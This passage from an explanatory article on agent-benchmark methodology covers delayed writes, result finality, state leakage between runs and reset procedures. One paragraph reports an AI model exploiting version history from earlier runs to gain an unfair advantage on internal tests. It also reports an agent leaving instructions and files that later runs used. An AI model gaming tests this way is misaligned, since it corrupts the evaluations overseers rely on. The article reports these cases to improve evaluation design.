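These calculations all assume that each run is labeled correctly. With a late commit, the label can depend on when the grader checks the database. In the earlier example, a grader that checked as soon as the agent reported success would have found one booking and passed the run, but a second booking appeared 50 seconds later.

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, call a result final only if no later event can change it. A grader can establish this in three ways:

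- It can block the pending effect and confirm that it can no longer happen.
- It can follow the effect until its outcome is known.
- It can show that the result is the same whatever the effect turns out to be.

The third way is useful when the agent has already failed. If the airline has two bookings and the task allows one, a third request still in transit cannot turn the failure into a success. If none of the three ways is possible, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend reporting the result as unresolved. For example, if 70 of 100 runs succeed, 20 fail and 10 remain unresolved, the success rate is between 70% and 80%.

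Whether a result is final also depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. An immediate check settles whether a booking exists when the agent stops, but not whether it exists within 24 hours.

### An experiment with delayed writes

To isolate the effect of timing, Casheekar and Tangirala replayed a fixed series of tool calls without a language model. One call asked a local service to write a value. The service acknowledged the request at once but applied the write after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. They scored 200 runs in each of three ways, and 150 of each 200 had a delay:

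| When the grader scores the run | Delayed writes that count as successes | Is the label final? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As soon as the run stops | 0 of 150 | No |
| After waiting for the write to finish | 150 of 150 | Yes |
| After cancelling the write and confirming the cancellation | 0 of 150 | Yes |

The immediate label was wrong in all 150 delayed cases, because every write later succeeded if left alone. In the 50 cases without a delay, it was always right. When the service finished each write before replying, all three methods agreed in all 600 runs.

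Waiting for pending requests and cancelling them can give the same run opposite final labels, so a benchmark's designer has to choose between them before the test. For a test of recovery, waiting is usually better. Suppose an agent carelessly resends a payment while the first request is still in transit. If the grader cancels the first request at the end of the run, the duplicate payment never happens and the agent passes.

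Waiting can take very little real time if the benchmark uses a simulated clock. The test software can stop the agent, move the clock past the longest possible delay, and then grade the result. For example, if a request can take up to two hours, grading after 30 simulated minutes is too early.

### When are two runs separate?

A result can be final and still affect the next run. In a second experiment, Casheekar and Tangirala replayed pairs of runs. Run A requested a delayed write, and run B then started with a fresh copy of the task but used the same service. They counted how often A's write changed the value that the grader checked in B:

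| How the pair ran | Pairs in which A changed B |
| --- | --- |
| A and B shared the service's data | 150 of 200 |
| A and B had separate data in the service | 0 of 200 |
| The test software waited for A's write, then restored and checked the data | 0 of 200 |
| A wrote nothing | 0 of 200 |
| B ran before A | 0 of 200 |

The 150 affected pairs were exactly those in which A's write was delayed. When A's write took effect immediately, B's setup overwrote it, so B was unaffected. The order of a reset matters for the same reason. If the test software restores the database while a request is still in transit, that request can change the restored database.

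Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays and the shared data, so their counts do not show how often existing benchmarks have this problem. But it does occur with real agents. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier runs. Casheekar and Tangirala also cite a UK AI Security Institute report about an agent that left instructions and files that later runs found and used.

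Such leaks make pass^k meaningless, because it assumes that the runs are independent. Eight successes count as only one if the first run left behind a correct booking that the other seven could find, and eight failures may count as only one if the first run took the last seat.

### What ten benchmarks disclose

Casheekar and Tangirala then reviewed the public papers and documentation of ten benchmarks: WebArena, WorkArena, OSWorld, SWE-bench, τ-bench, ToolSandbox, TheAgentCompany, RE-Bench, Cybench and AgentCanary. They looked for three kinds of information:

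| What the documentation covers | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the benchmark resets or deliberately keeps its state | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What happens to unfinished operations before scoring | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Why the runs can count as separate | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

None of the ten benchmarks has an explicit general rule for unfinished operations. The six in the "not reported" column let agents use browsers or command lines, or run long computations, any of which might still be changing something during grading. In many cases, the documentation describes a reset but not how to check that it worked.

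Casheekar and Tangirala selected the ten benchmarks for variety, and only one person coded the documents. A benchmark may also have safeguards that its documentation leaves out. The review is therefore evidence about what readers can verify, and doesn't show that any particular score is wrong.

τ-bench and ToolSandbox are the two benchmarks marked "not applicable", because their tools finish changing the simulated data before they reply. If someone added late commits to either benchmark to test recovery, that benchmark would need a rule for requests still pending when the agent stops.

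### Lasting effects within a run, a clean start for the next

Side effects have to persist until the grader has finished, and must be gone before the next run starts. A benchmark can achieve both in the following order:

1. The test software restores the starting state and compares it with a saved copy.
2. The agent works, and its effects stay in place unless it reverses them with the tools it has been given.
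3. The agent stops, and the test software blocks any new calls from it, including automatic retries by the harness.
4. The simulated clock moves forward until every pending request has finished or the declared observation period has ended.
5. The grader reads the final state and the effect ledger.
6. The test software discards the environment or resets it, and checks the result.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* takes a similar precaution with its starting states. The test software restores a snapshot, replays the recorded steps and keeps the case only if the resulting state matches the recorded one. However, each agent runs each case only once, so the results may still be unreliable despite this check.

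A reset has to cover more than the main database. Message queues, caches, login sessions, files and the agent's own memory can all carry state into the next run. So can the service's list of used idempotency keys, which is less obvious. UndoBench derives its keys from the task and the inputs of the call, so two runs of the same task can produce the same key. If a benchmark restored the bookings but kept the old keys, the service would treat the second run's booking as a repeat and reply that it was already complete. No booking would be created, and the agent would fail even though it had done everything right.

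Giving each run its own copy of the services avoids most of these problems and lets several runs happen at once. Separate customer accounts alone may not be enough, because two travellers can still compete for the last seat on a flight if their runs use the same copy of the airline's service.

To keep track of what might still change, Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record". The test software adds an entry whenever an action starts something that could continue after the run or affect another one. For a booking request that has timed out, the entry would include:

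- the run, the time and the call that started the request
- the service that controls it and a reference number for looking it up
- its status, such as pending, complete, failed or cancelled
- what could still happen to it, and by when
- whether another run could see the result
- the latest check of its status, and how the analysis deals with it if it is still open

This record lists effects that may still happen, unlike an effect ledger, which lists those that already have. An empty record shows only that the test software detected no pending effects, since it can miss effects it does not monitor.

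### A deliberate series on one lasting system

Some tests are meant to carry effects over. When an agent keeps a company's accounts for a month, its earlier mistakes affect its later work, and a reset after each task would hide those consequences. AgentCanary, for example, keeps state between the sessions of a declared multi-session task but isolates it from other tasks.

Casheekar and Tangirala recommend treating such a connected series as one observation. If an agent works through the same series of 30 tasks on each of ten fresh copies of a system, it does 300 tasks but produces only ten independent observations. The researcher can score each series and use the variation among the ten scores to estimate the uncertainty. Here, pass^k is the probability that k separate series all succeed.

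The same issue arises when several agents interact within one run. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) describes runs with eight interacting agents and bases its main statistical tests on whole runs. If the correlation among the eight agents were 0.5, they would provide only about as much statistical information as 1.8 independent agents.

The score for a series has to distinguish new mistakes from old ones. Suppose the agent pays an invoice twice on the first day, which leaves the account short of money for the next three. A grader that compares each day's balance with the ideal balance would count this one mistake as four failures. It could instead grade each task from the state the agent inherited, and separately score the state of the accounts at the end. The first score measures how often the agent makes new mistakes, and the second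 measures whether it notices and repairs old ones.

It also helps to run the same 30 tasks separately, each from a clean start. If the agent does well on a task from a clean start but badly when it comes late in the series, the changes it made during earlier tasks may be responsible. The long message history might also be the cause, so another set of runs could keep the altered accounts but clear the agent's memory. Changing the order of the tasks between series would show whether the later ones are harder.
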